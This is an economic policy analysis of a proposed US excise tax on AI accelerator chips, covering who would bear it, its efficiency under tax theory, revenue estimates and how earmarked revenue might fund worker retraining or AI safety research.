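In October, CCIA doubled its estimate to $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs. The effective tax rate hadn't changed. The estimate grew because CCIA moved the period to 2027–2031 and used a larger forecast of data center spending, which reflected companies' plans to build more.

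A 10 percent excise on accelerators would be far milder than the tariff CCIA studied. If accelerators make up half of the equipment cost, they are about 34 percent of the cost of a data center, and the full tax would add 3.4 percent to that cost.

### Hyperscalers, laboratories, startups and universities

The buyers' share of the tax would fall first on whoever purchased the chips, usually a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler couldn't immediately pass it on to cloud customers, because rents depend on how much computing is available, and the tax wouldn't change that overnight. Rents would rise only as companies installed fewer new chips than they would have without the tax. Hyperscalers can wait for rents to rise. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* argues that they can absorb higher server costs for a time, while small laboratories and startups can't. Some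 hyperscalers also sell chips, so they would bear part of the sellers' share too, as Google would on its TPUs.

Developers that borrow to build data centers have less room to absorb the tax. The 3.4 percent cost increase from a 10 percent excise is about a fifth of the 15.6 percent increase that CCIA says would eliminate their expected profit. Most projects should therefore survive the tax, though those already in trouble might not.

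AI laboratories rent most of their computing, so how soon the tax raised their costs would depend on their contracts. A fixed rent protects the laboratory until the contract ends, unless the contract lets the cloud company add new taxes. Anthropic has long contracts, but it also buys so much short-term computing that it would be exposed to the tax before they end. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

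A laboratory can recover the tax more easily on the computing it uses to answer customers' questions than on the computing it uses for training. Each question adds to a laboratory's costs, so competing laboratories would all have a reason to charge more. Training costs the same however many customers the model attracts, so a tax on it is more likely to reduce profits or the amount of research.

The tax would burden developers with little revenue most. In the training example, a 10 percent tax with full pass-through raised costs by 3.7 percent. The table applies that increase to three companies' computing bills.

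| Company and period | Revenue | Computing | Added cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $335 million | 2% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $6.7 million | 13% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | $7.2 million | 27% |

MiniMax and Z.ai wouldn't owe an American excise on chips installed in China, but an American startup with similar accounts would have the same difficulty and would have to ask its investors for the money. All three estimated increases are probably too high, because rent also covers the cloud company's profit, which makes accelerators a smaller share of what a renter pays.

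Universities have no customers or investors to help cover the tax. A $5 million grant buys 142 accelerators at $35,000 each but only 129 at $38,500. Their role in large-scale AI has already shrunk. Companies own 80 percent of AI supercomputers, up from 40 percent in 2019, according to research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. The January tariff's exemption for data centers does little for campus machine rooms because, according to CCIA, it covers only sites above 100 megawatts. Universities would have to rely on the tariff's separate exemptions for research and public-sector use. Under an excise without similar exemptions, they would pay the same rate per chip as Microsoft.

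## Whether taxing chips is an efficient way to raise money

Companies buy accelerators to produce other things. Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971) that, under certain conditions, governments shouldn't raise money by taxing goods of that kind. Economists call this result production efficiency, and critics of chip taxes usually start from it.

### How a tax on an input wastes resources

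Suppose a company sells online tutoring to families and can serve a thousand pupils in two ways. Method A uses AI for most lessons, while method B uses fewer chips and more human tutors. The example uses invented figures and assumes that the chip's buyer bears the whole tax.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at $35,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Tutors and other costs | $30,000 | $67,000 |
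| Total cost without a tax | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| Total cost with a 10 percent chip tax | $107,000 | $105,500 |

Without a tax, the company chooses method A. The excise makes method B cheaper than method A, so the company switches and the government collects $3,500 on one chip. If competition keeps the price of tutoring equal to its cost, families pay $5,500 more than before. The government gets $3,500 of that, and the other $2,000 covers the extra cost of method B. If Congress had instead taxed tutoring by $5,500, families would have paid the same price, the company would have kept method A, and the government would have collected $2,000 more. The additional work for tutors isn't counted as a gain, on the assumption that they could do equally valuable work elsewhere.

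The general proof starts from the fact that taxes on final goods and wages let the government set the prices households face, whatever companies pay one another. Suppose the government has chosen the best prices it can, but the economy still wastes resources. The government could then slightly cut the price of something households buy and never sell, such as electricity, and the economy could use the wasted resources to meet the extra demand. Some households would be better off and none worse off, so the original prices weren't the best. The best tax system therefore wastes nothing in production, which rules out taxes that push companies toward methods like B.

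The proof assumes that companies make no pure profit, or that the government taxes all of it away. It also assumes that the government can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate, and that production has no side effects on households. Nvidia's profits clearly violate the first assumption, and much of the debate over taxing robots and AI is about the second.

Diamond and Mirrlees also make an exception for trade. A country whose purchases don't affect world prices shouldn't put tariffs on intermediate goods, but "if there is a monopoly position to be exploited, it should be." The United States buys enough of the world's accelerators to have some influence over their price. But the gain would be limited, because many of the sellers' shareholders are American, and other governments might retaliate.

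### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

An accelerator lasts for years, so it is capital as well as an input. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) classify a compute tax as a tax on reproducible capital, meaning capital that people can make more of. Such a tax reduces the normal return, the minimum that investors need to put up money, so people save and invest less. In their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax that raises the same money and leaves nobody worse off. That result depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely.

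Taken literally, this reasoning would reverse the usual definition of a taxable chip. The government would tax a gaming card that a household buys for entertainment like other consumption, because the card is a final good, and would exempt a B200 in a data center.

The authors consider two possible stages of an economy transformed by AI. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then raise less. In the model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

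s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

where s is labor's share of output and ε measures how strongly hours worked respond to pay. With s at two-thirds and ε at 0.5, the maximum is half of output. It falls below 25 percent, roughly what American governments now collect from all taxes, only when labor's share drops below about 29 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in this stage, including taxes on AI services that households buy. A compute tax is a secondary option for a country that can't tax consumption heavily enough and has very unequal wealth. In such a country, introducing a small tax on capital where there was none does little damage to investment and moves a useful amount of money from rich to poor.

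In the second stage, autonomous AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would miss that output, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow, which the paper compares to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 percent.

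A one-time excise can approximate a yearly tax. If a $35,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, a yearly 4 percent tax on its remaining value totals $4,200, ignoring interest, the same as a 12 percent excise. But companies own today's data centers, and those companies' profits belong to people, so the second stage gives little support for an excise now.

### Taxing Nvidia's profit instead

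Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on the producers of computing hardware separately. If Nvidia earns more than it needs to keep designing and selling chips, the excess is economic rent, and the government can take some of it without reducing supply. Nvidia's gross margin overstates that rent because part of it repays years of research, including research that could have failed.

A profits tax captures economic rent with less distortion than an excise does, because it doesn't change which price is most profitable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that a profits tax wouldn't change companies' decisions to automate, whereas a charge per unit would. Although this makes a profits tax useless for discouraging automation, it also makes it an attractive way to raise money.

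The invented monopolist from the comparison of specific and percentage taxes illustrates the difference. It earned $625 million before tax. A 10 percent excise raised $86.9 million and increased the price by $556. A 13.9 percent tax on profits would raise the same amount without changing the price. The seller would be about as well off as under the excise, and buyers would avoid about $13.6 million in higher prices.

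An ordinary profits tax can still discourage investment if companies can't deduct its full cost at once. A cash-flow tax avoids this by letting them deduct the whole investment immediately, but not interest. Suppose a designer spends $1 billion on a chip and investors require an 8 percent return. Under a 20 percent cash-flow tax, the government refunds $200 million at the start. If the chip brings in $1.08 billion a year later, the designer pays $216 million, which equals the refund plus 8 percent, so the tax costs it nothing. If the chip brings in $3 billion, the designer pays $600 million, and the government gains 20 percent of the excess return. But the government also bears its share of the loss when a chip fails, and a high return may only compensate investors for taking a large risk.

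The excise has two advantages over a profits tax. During a shortage, some of it could fall on TSMC and SK Hynix, whose foreign profits an American profits tax wouldn't reach. Companies can also move reported profit to a low-tax country more easily than they can move a data center full of chips. But an excise charges a struggling chip startup at the same rate as Nvidia. A profits tax also reaches what Google earns by using its own TPUs, without needing a constructive price. The profits tax is the better choice for taxing American companies' rents.

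Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that existing taxes already tax this rent. The corporate tax takes 21 percent of profit, and shareholders can owe up to 23.8 percent of what remains, for a combined top rate of about 40 percent. That weakens the case for a new tax, but it doesn't show that 40 percent is the right rate for rent, which in theory could be taxed much more heavily.

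### The critics and the case for a subsidy

Albrecht applies the principle of production efficiency to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which would all cost more under a compute tax. He also thinks workers would pay through lower wages, because investors would supply less of the equipment that makes them productive.

Albrecht then asks whether the government should subsidize computing instead. Chipmakers may learn from producing more chips, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone. Computing may also resemble electricity or steam power, whose inventors captured only part of the value that other people created with them. If so, companies buy too little computing, and the right tax rate is below zero. But Albrecht doubts that anyone knows how to design such a subsidy, and notes that Nvidia may capture most of the benefit of its own learning. A subsidy would also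 be badly timed. If it worked like the excise in reverse while chips were scarce, American buyers would keep only about $980 of a $3,500 subsidy. Any harm that AI does, which is left out of this case for a subsidy, could also push the right rate back above zero.

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* focuses more on growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year through 2035, compared with rates often above 3 percent in the 1960s, and ITIF expects much of any improvement to come from AI. It warns that a tax would slow AI adoption and move data centers to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

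ITIF gives no estimate of how large these effects would be. Because chip prices fall so quickly, a 10 percent excise would mainly delay productivity gains rather than reduce their long-run growth, unless it slowed the improvement of chips. Relocation is a stronger objection because an American excise wouldn't apply to chips installed abroad.

### Is labor taxed more than equipment?

The main reply to the critics is that the tax system already favors machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on labor is between 25.5 and 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

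Suppose a company can pay $100 for a worker to do a task, including $25 in tax, or $96 for a machine, including $5 in tax. It chooses the machine and saves $4. But before tax, the worker costs $75 and the machine costs $91. If the worker would otherwise be unemployed and values the time at $75, the company has used $91 of resources to save $75. The production efficiency argument against taxing machines doesn't rule out a tax to correct this, because it applies only when the government has already set other taxes at their best levels.

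Acemoglu and colleagues put those levels at 18.22 percent for labor and 26.65 percent for capital. Moving to them would raise employment by about 4 percent and leave no reason for a special tax on automation. If Congress can't change the other taxes, the best remedy in their model is a 10.15 percent automation tax, which would raise employment by 1.14 percent.

A chip excise is a poor substitute for the automation tax. The automation tax applies only where machines do tasks in which people have the advantage, while the excise would also apply to chips used to forecast the weather. If the general tax on capital can also change, the best policy in the model is to cut it slightly and tax automation more. In the Brookings summary of *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu favors removing artificial incentives such as bonus depreciation. Wyden's and Warner's bills come closer to that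 than a chip excise would.

Michel disputes the comparison between labor and capital, arguing that companies deduct wages immediately, so letting them deduct equipment immediately treats the two alike. He cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax on labor is 17 percent, and work by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that generally puts effective tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that a store's self-checkout machine frees its cashiers for other work.

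Part of this dispute is about which tax rate to measure. Average tax rates include the tax on very profitable investments, but a company deciding whether to buy one more accelerator cares about the tax on that purchase, which is low because the company can deduct the cost immediately. Michel makes a better point about payroll taxes, which is that the employer's share doesn't make a worker more expensive than a machine if wages fall enough to offset it.

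### Steering technology and taxing robots

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, offer another reason to depart from production efficiency. A tax on technology that replaces workers can encourage inventors to develop technology that makes workers more productive. The benefit is larger where the safety net works badly. It also grows as machines begin to reduce the value of labor, then shrinks once labor has lost so much value that direct redistribution works better.

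Korinek and Lockwood think a compute tax could steer technology in the same way, but a tax on chips would do so crudely. An H200 can help a nurse read a scan or replace a call-center worker, and the importer owes the same tax either way. The excise would favor AI that uses less computing, whether or not it helps workers.

Models of robot taxes rely on a related argument. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) assumes that robots replace routine workers and help better-paid ones, and that the tax authority sees people's incomes but not their occupations. If the government treats low incomes generously, well-paid workers can cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government be more generous to routine workers. The tax is worthwhile when older workers can't change occupations, and the best rate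 falls to zero once they retire.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar conclusion using measured effects of robots on wages. According to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, the published version puts the best tax rate at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, and that rate may fall as robots spread.

The last column of the table converts each rate into an excise on accelerators. The conversion treats a finished data center as the robot and assumes that accelerators make up 34 percent of the center's cost and that buyers bear the whole tax.

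| Model | Best tax rate | Equivalent chip excise |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2018 | 5.1% | 15% |
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2028 | 2.2% | 6% |
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2038 | 0.6% | 2% |
| Costinot and Werning | 1 to 3.7% | 3 to 11% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, other taxes unchanged | 10.15% | 30% |

A 10 percent chip excise is therefore within the range of these models, but they describe robots and older software. AI may do more than those technologies to replace well-paid office workers. If it lowers high wages more than low ones, the argument about the wage gap could favor a subsidy rather than a tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

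The gains from a chip tax may also be tiny. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) finds that it is best to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them as they become cheaper. But it also finds that changing the income tax achieves most of the benefit, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

### Where theory ends and facts begin

Jacquet and Lehmann's *Generalized Production Efficiency* (2025) shows that even with imperfect competition, the case for leaving production undistorted depends on whether the government can tax the income from each factor of production separately. Scandinavian countries tax labor and capital under separate schedules, so they can offset a change that helps one at the expense of the other. Neither they nor the United States can do the same for two kinds of worker who earn the same income. The robot-tax models account for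 that limit, while Albrecht's argument largely sets it aside.

Economists also disagree about how to model saving. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a tax on capital reduces its supply by a limited amount, much as a wage tax reduces work, so the best tax on capital in their model is well above zero. If savers would instead supply almost unlimited capital at a fixed return, there would be little case for taxing it. Evidence on how savers respond to taxes could narrow this disagreement.

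Researchers also disagree about what is happening to labor's share of income. Acemoglu and colleagues report that in private business outside farming, it fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Michel instead measures labor's share of national income after taxes and depreciation, and finds it close to its long-run average of 69 percent. ITIF calculates that labor's share would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. These figures are good evidence that the tax base hasn't collapsed, but weak evidence of how more capable AI will affect it.

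Companies respond to modest changes in the tax on machines. South Korea cut its tax credit for automation from 7 to 3 percent for large companies in 2018, and robot installations fell, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). Critics can cite the lost investment, and supporters can cite the slower automation. To judge between them, we would need to know what happened to the workers the robots would have replaced.

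Whether a chip excise is efficient also depends on what Congress would do instead. The United States has no national consumption tax, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all existing taxes with one would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. A chip excise is a worse way to raise money than a modest tax on final consumption or a well-designed profits tax, but it might do less damage than raising taxes on wages further, especially while chip sellers bear most of the excise.

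## How much a chip tax would raise and what it could fund

A 10 percent excise on accelerators used in the United States would raise about $19 billion a year at the autumn 2026 pace of sales. That is less than 0.5 percent of federal revenue, but far more than anyone now spends on AI safety research. The estimate rests on several guesses, and the revenue could double or fall by three-quarters within a few years.

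### From Nvidia's sales to a US tax base

Nobody publishes a count of accelerator sales in the United States, so the estimate starts from Nvidia's reported revenue. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the data center share at about 93 percent. We can't multiply chips by price because Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price for its new Rubin systems, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

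Data center sales include networking, which the excise would not cover. Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion of computing sales and $14.8 billion of networking sales for the quarter that ended in April, so networking was about 20 percent of the total. Nvidia's new reporting categories divide sales by type of customer rather than into computing and networking. Networking had been growing faster than computing, so its share may be higher now. Computing sales also include ordinary processors and some software, so the estimate subtracts another 5 percent.

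Other companies' chips are harder to value. AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), but that includes ordinary server processors, which were selling very well. The estimate assumes $3.5 billion for accelerators. For chips designed by cloud companies, the best clue is Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for one quarter in early 2026, as listed by VoxBooster, a website that compiles statistics. Some of that revenue comes from networking, but Broadcom has shipped many more TPUs since then, and other suppliers also make custom chips. The estimate uses $12 billion, which is little better than a guess.

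| Step | Quarter ended October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | $115.8 billion |
| Data centers only | $107.6 billion |
| Without networking | $86.4 billion |
| Without ordinary processors and software | $82.1 billion |
| With AMD's accelerators | $85.6 billion |
| With custom chips at the supplier's price | $97.6 billion |
| Used in the United States (72 percent) | $70.3 billion |
| Yearly base at that pace | $281 billion |

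Customs data suggest that this base may be too large. The same method gives about $107 billion of accelerators for February through July 2026. Hsiao counted $143.2 billion of imports from January through June. If accelerators made up half to five-eighths of that total, they were worth $72 billion to $90 billion. Some chips enter under other customs codes, but the true base could still be a sixth to a third smaller than estimated.

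### What three tax rates would raise

Buyers would order fewer chips, and sellers would accept lower prices. Suppose the two sides split the tax evenly and buyers order 1 percent fewer chips for each 1 percent increase in what they pay. With a tax of 10 percent of the seller's price, the seller's price falls by 4.8 percent, the buyer's cost rises by 4.8 percent, and orders drop by 4.8 percent. The taxable value is then 0.952 × 0.952, or about 91 percent of what it was. For a tax rate t and an original base B, revenue is

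t × B × (2 ÷ (2 + t))²

The government would gain less than that amount. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue from tax bills for Congress, assumes that money paid in excise tax is no longer available as profit or wages, so income and payroll tax receipts fall. To account for this, it usually subtracts roughly a quarter of an excise's revenue. The same effect reduced the projected gain from the medical device tax.

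| Tax rate | If sales didn't change | After buyers and sellers respond | After the 25 percent offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $14.1 billion | $13.4 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 10 percent | $28.1 billion | $25.5 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 25 percent | $70.3 billion | $55.5 billion | $41.6 billion |

The standard offset may be too large for accelerators. If TSMC and SK Hynix bore part of the tax, some of the lost profit would be income that the United States doesn't tax.

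The choice of base matters more than the offset. The next table keeps the rate at 10 percent and the other assumptions unchanged.

| Base | Yearly sales | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters through October 2026 | $218 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Latest quarter times four | $281 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Same, with other companies' chips valued like Nvidia's | $394 billion | $26.8 billion |
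| Nvidia's forecast for the year ending January 2028 | $450 billion | $30.6 billion |

The low figure comes from Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform*, which lists data center sales by quarter. Including the latest quarter, these sales total $334 billion over a year, twice the previous year's total. The third row shows how much the tax base depends on the rule for chips that are never sold. Valuing other designers' chips at Nvidia's price per unit of computing would add $113 billion to the base.

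*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027 and growth of 75 percent in the following year. The last row uses these figures and assumes that the rest of the industry grows at the same pace.

### Against the federal budget

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, including about $1.75 trillion in payroll taxes. A net $19.1 billion is 0.4 percent of the total, or four days of payroll taxes. The 25 percent tax would raise nine days' worth. Before the offset, the 10 percent tax would raise about as much as the federal gasoline tax.

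A chip excise couldn't replace taxes on work. About 85 percent of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes (O'Neil 2025, *Taxing AI to serve public good*). If AI reduced taxable wages by 1.1 percent, the lost payroll taxes alone would offset the revenue from a 10 percent excise.

Michel makes the same point with a more extreme example. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion in a year, and even a 100 percent tax on that amount wouldn't cover the federal deficit, assuming no one changed their behavior in response. This is a good argument against expecting a chip tax to finance the government or a large basic income, but it isn't relevant to whether the tax could pay for a $5 billion program.

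A chip tax would also do little to reduce the national debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article by Gordon and Patel, describes scenarios from a budget study in which AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, mainly through faster growth and higher income. A chip tax that raised 0.06 percent of GDP every year for 30 years would lower it by about 2 points, not counting interest. Gordon and Patel warn of a "fiscal illusion" in which Congress passes a narrow AI tax and believes it has dealt with the larger problem. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

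### How durable the revenue would be

Revenue from a tax on new chips would depend on how fast companies were adding computing power rather than on how much they used. It would therefore not be the "steady source of revenue" for overseeing AI that Faivre and Cen argue a tax on the AI sector would provide.

Suppose total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and then stops growing. For every 100 chips in use at the start of the first year, companies buy another 160. In the second year, they only replace chips that wear out or become obsolete. If that is a fifth of the 260, they buy 52, about two-thirds fewer. If performance per dollar improves at its average rate, each unit of computing also costs 31 percent less than the year before, so spending falls by 78 percent, even if AI use hasn't fallen. The real drop could be larger, because most of the 260 chips would be too new to replace.

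| Change | Net revenue from a 10 percent tax |
|---|---|
| None | $19.1 billion |
| US share of new chips falls from 72 to 60 percent | $15.9 billion |
| Spending on chips falls by a third | $12.7 billion |
| Capacity stops growing, chips last five years | $4.3 billion |
| Capacity stops growing, chips last seven years | $3.1 billion |

World chip sales fell by about 32 percent in 2001, after the dot-com boom. Investors were worried about a similar drop in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., although Nvidia's sales were still growing by 20 percent a quarter. A fall in share prices doesn't directly reduce excise revenue, but it makes it harder for companies to raise money for more chips.

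The mix of buyers has also become riskier. Nvidia's sales to data center customers other than the hyperscalers rose from $20.1 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026 to $40.3 billion two quarters later, while its sales to hyperscalers grew by 15 percent. The faster-growing group includes specialized AI cloud companies, several of which rely heavily on borrowed money and might have to cut orders quickly if lenders became nervous.

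Even as computing gets less expensive, revenue from a percentage tax would grow as long as the computing capacity sold grew faster than performance per dollar. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown by 45 percent a year, so spending should grow by about 72 percent a year. If the capacity sold grew by only 45 percent a year, spending would be flat, and with slower growth it would fall.

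More efficient models could have the same effect. A developer that needs half as much computing to train a model might buy fewer chips, and Gordon and Patel note that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. So far, developers have instead used the savings to train larger models and serve more customers, and spending has risen, but it is unclear how long that will continue.

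Relocation threatens revenue more than lower chip prices do, because the government loses the whole tax on a chip installed in Canada. A 10 percent tax creates little incentive to relocate, since it adds at most 3.4 percent to the cost of a data center. A 25 percent tax would add as much as 8.5 percent, enough to matter to a company choosing between two otherwise similar sites, so the 25 percent row in the revenue table is probably too optimistic.

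Gordon and Patel's central objection is that a tax can't both curb AI sharply and raise a lot of money, because curbing AI shrinks the tax base. The revenue formula supports a weaker version of this. A 100 percent tax would cut purchases by a third and the taxable value by 56 percent, but it would still raise $125 billion before the offset. Each percentage point of tax would raise less than half as much as it does at a 10 percent rate. If many data centers moved abroad, or buyers were more sensitive to price than the formula assumes, total revenue could fall too.

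### How earmarking works

When Congress earmarks a tax, companies pay the money to the Treasury, which credits the same amount to a trust fund, an account showing how much the government may spend on a given purpose. The Treasury spends the cash on whatever is due that day and records what it owes the fund. O'Neil compares an earmarked AI tax to the American gasoline tax, which pays for highways, and the British television fee, which supports the BBC.

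A trust fund normally receives a tax's full revenue, without the 25 percent offset. A fund financed by the 10 percent chip excise would receive $25.5 billion a year, but the government's net revenue would rise by only $19.1 billion. Spending all of the fund's annual receipts would therefore add $6.4 billion a year to the deficit.

The Highway Trust Fund, which Congress created in 1956, shows what happens when a fund's tax revenue doesn't keep up with its spending. Congress hasn't raised the gasoline tax since 1993, and cars now use less fuel per mile. Since 2008, Congress has moved more than $270 billion into the fund from general revenue and elsewhere, so roads still got built, but drivers no longer paid for all of them through the tax.

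All the taxes dedicated to the Superfund program for cleaning up toxic waste expired at the end of 1995. The fund had almost run out by 2003, and Congress paid for cleanups mostly from general revenue until it brought the taxes back in 2021 and 2022. A chip tax might lapse too if the industry lobbied against renewing it.

The closest parallel may be the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which uses an excise tax on coal to pay benefits to miners with lung disease when no mining company can be held responsible. American coal production has fallen by about half since 2008, but miners who breathed the dust decades ago still need the benefits. The fund owed the Treasury more than $4 billion in 2017, and in 2018 GAO projected that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050. Early borrowing and interest contributed to the fund's problems, along with falling coal sales.

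### Whether earmarked money adds to spending

A legislature can offset earmarked money by cutting a program's ordinary funding. If Congress already spent $3 billion a year on worker training and a new fund added $2 billion, Congress could cut its ordinary funding to $1 billion and leave the total at $3 billion.

Studies of American states suggest that money earmarked for a program partly replaces its existing funding. William Evans and Ping Zhang estimated in 2007 that each dollar of lottery profit earmarked for schools increased school spending by 50 to 70 cents. Brian Knight found in 2002 that states receiving more federal highway aid cut their own highway spending by almost as much. Unlike states, which usually have to balance their budgets, Congress can run a deficit, so it has less need to take money out of an existing program. But the evidence is still a good reason to doubt that every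 earmarked dollar would increase spending by a dollar.

Chip tax revenue could most easily replace existing funding in programs that already have large budgets. Worker training is therefore more at risk of this than AI safety research, which gets very little federal money. Congress can attach conditions to limit such replacement. For example, the federal excise on guns and ammunition pays for wildlife conservation, and a state can receive its share only if it reserves its hunting license fees for its wildlife agency. That condition protects the fees, but it can't stop a state from cutting other conservation spending.

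### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Kelly's proposed fund would pay for worker training and energy and water infrastructure. *AI for America*, published by his office, calls for mandatory spending, which continues each year without a new vote in Congress. That would protect the fund from annual budget fights, but not from a fall in its own revenue.

The plan suggests raising the money through charges for heavy use of power, water and land, a share of the profits from AI advertising tools, or a share of AI windfalls. It doesn't mention chips. A chip excise would be easier to collect than any charge on "windfalls", a term Congress would first have to define. But Kelly wants the largest AI developers to pay, and a chip tax would reach them only indirectly, through Nvidia's prices and cloud companies' rental fees.

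Kelly would also consider moving money from outdated federal programs into the fund. That may be sensible, but it would make the fund's total a poor measure of new spending.

Congress might find such a fund easier to pass than most AI legislation. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can approve tax and spending bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. That procedure suits a chip tax and direct payments to workers, but senators could use its rules to strike provisions that have little effect on the budget, such as new safety standards for AI developers.

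### Safety research and displaced workers

O'Neil lists AI safety research among the possible uses of an AI tax, along with power grids, retraining and unemployment insurance. Safety research would be by far the cheapest of these. The US government's AI testing center, part of the Commerce Department, had about $10 million a year in 2024 and 2025. Its British counterpart had roughly £66 million. Rough estimates put independent and charitable spending on AI safety worldwide at $100 million to $200 million in 2024, excluding AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Those budgets have probably grown since.

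One percent of the revenue from a 10 percent excise would be $191 million, enough to double many of these budgets at once. A tax of a quarter of 1 percent, or about $88 on a $35,000 accelerator, would raise roughly $500 million. Safety researchers might at first struggle to make good use of much more than that, because few people have the training. Congress could also find $500 million in the ordinary budget, so safety research is a weak reason for a high tax rate.

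Helping displaced workers costs much more. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, is the usual model. After 2015, Congress limited its training budget to $450 million a year, and the program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Kelly's plan calls the program underfunded and proposes a more generous version for workers displaced by AI.

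The old program included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 a year would have received the maximum. Covering a million such workers would cost $10 billion over two years, or $5 billion a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner.

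Retraining costs more per person, mainly because people need an income while they study. A $10,000 course plus 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits at $480 a week comes to about $22,500. The 10 percent excise could pay for about 850,000 people a year to retrain. Kelly's plan cites a forecast of 12 million job transitions by 2030. If there were 2.4 million transitions a year and everyone needed this help, the cost would be $54 billion, nearly three times the revenue. But many people change jobs without help, so the excise might cover most of those who need it.

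The evidence on retraining is mixed. A 2012 evaluation found that people in the Trade Adjustment Assistance program earned less after four years than similar workers outside it. A later study by Hyman compared workers whose cases went to stricter and more lenient investigators. It found that the program raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Wage insurance may be a better first use of the money, since it costs less and pays only people who have found work.

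### When revenue falls and need rises

Companies pay the excise when they buy chips, but workers may lose their jobs years later. A bank might rent computing in 2027, spend two years changing how it handles loans, and lay off its loan officers in 2029. By then, chip purchases, and the revenue from taxing them, could have dropped to the level needed to replace old chips. A recession would make the shortfall worse, because companies would cut chip orders and jobs at the same time. Revenue would be high when displaced workers needed help only if AI kept replacing workers while companies were still rapidly adding computing power.

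A reserve would help for a while. Suppose the fund gains $19.1 billion a year for three years, spends $5 billion a year and saves the rest. By the time computing capacity stops growing, it has saved $42.3 billion. Revenue then falls to $4.3 billion a year, while the cost of helping workers rises to $19 billion a year. The reserve would cover the gap for just under three years. Congress would have to leave the reserve unspent until then, and the saving would be real only if the government borrowed less in the years of high revenue.

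During recessions, states can borrow from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits and repay the loans later from taxes on employers. A chip fund could borrow in the same way, but it would have trouble repaying if chip sales never recovered, as the coal fund's debt shows. An annual charge on installed chips would bring in steadier revenue than a tax on new ones but require more administration. It is safer to pay for entitlement benefits from general revenue, with the chip tax as one contribution to it. Cutting grants for safety research or power lines in a bad year would do less harm, although researchers also need contracts that last longer than a chip boom.

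## Using a chip tax to slow frontier AI development

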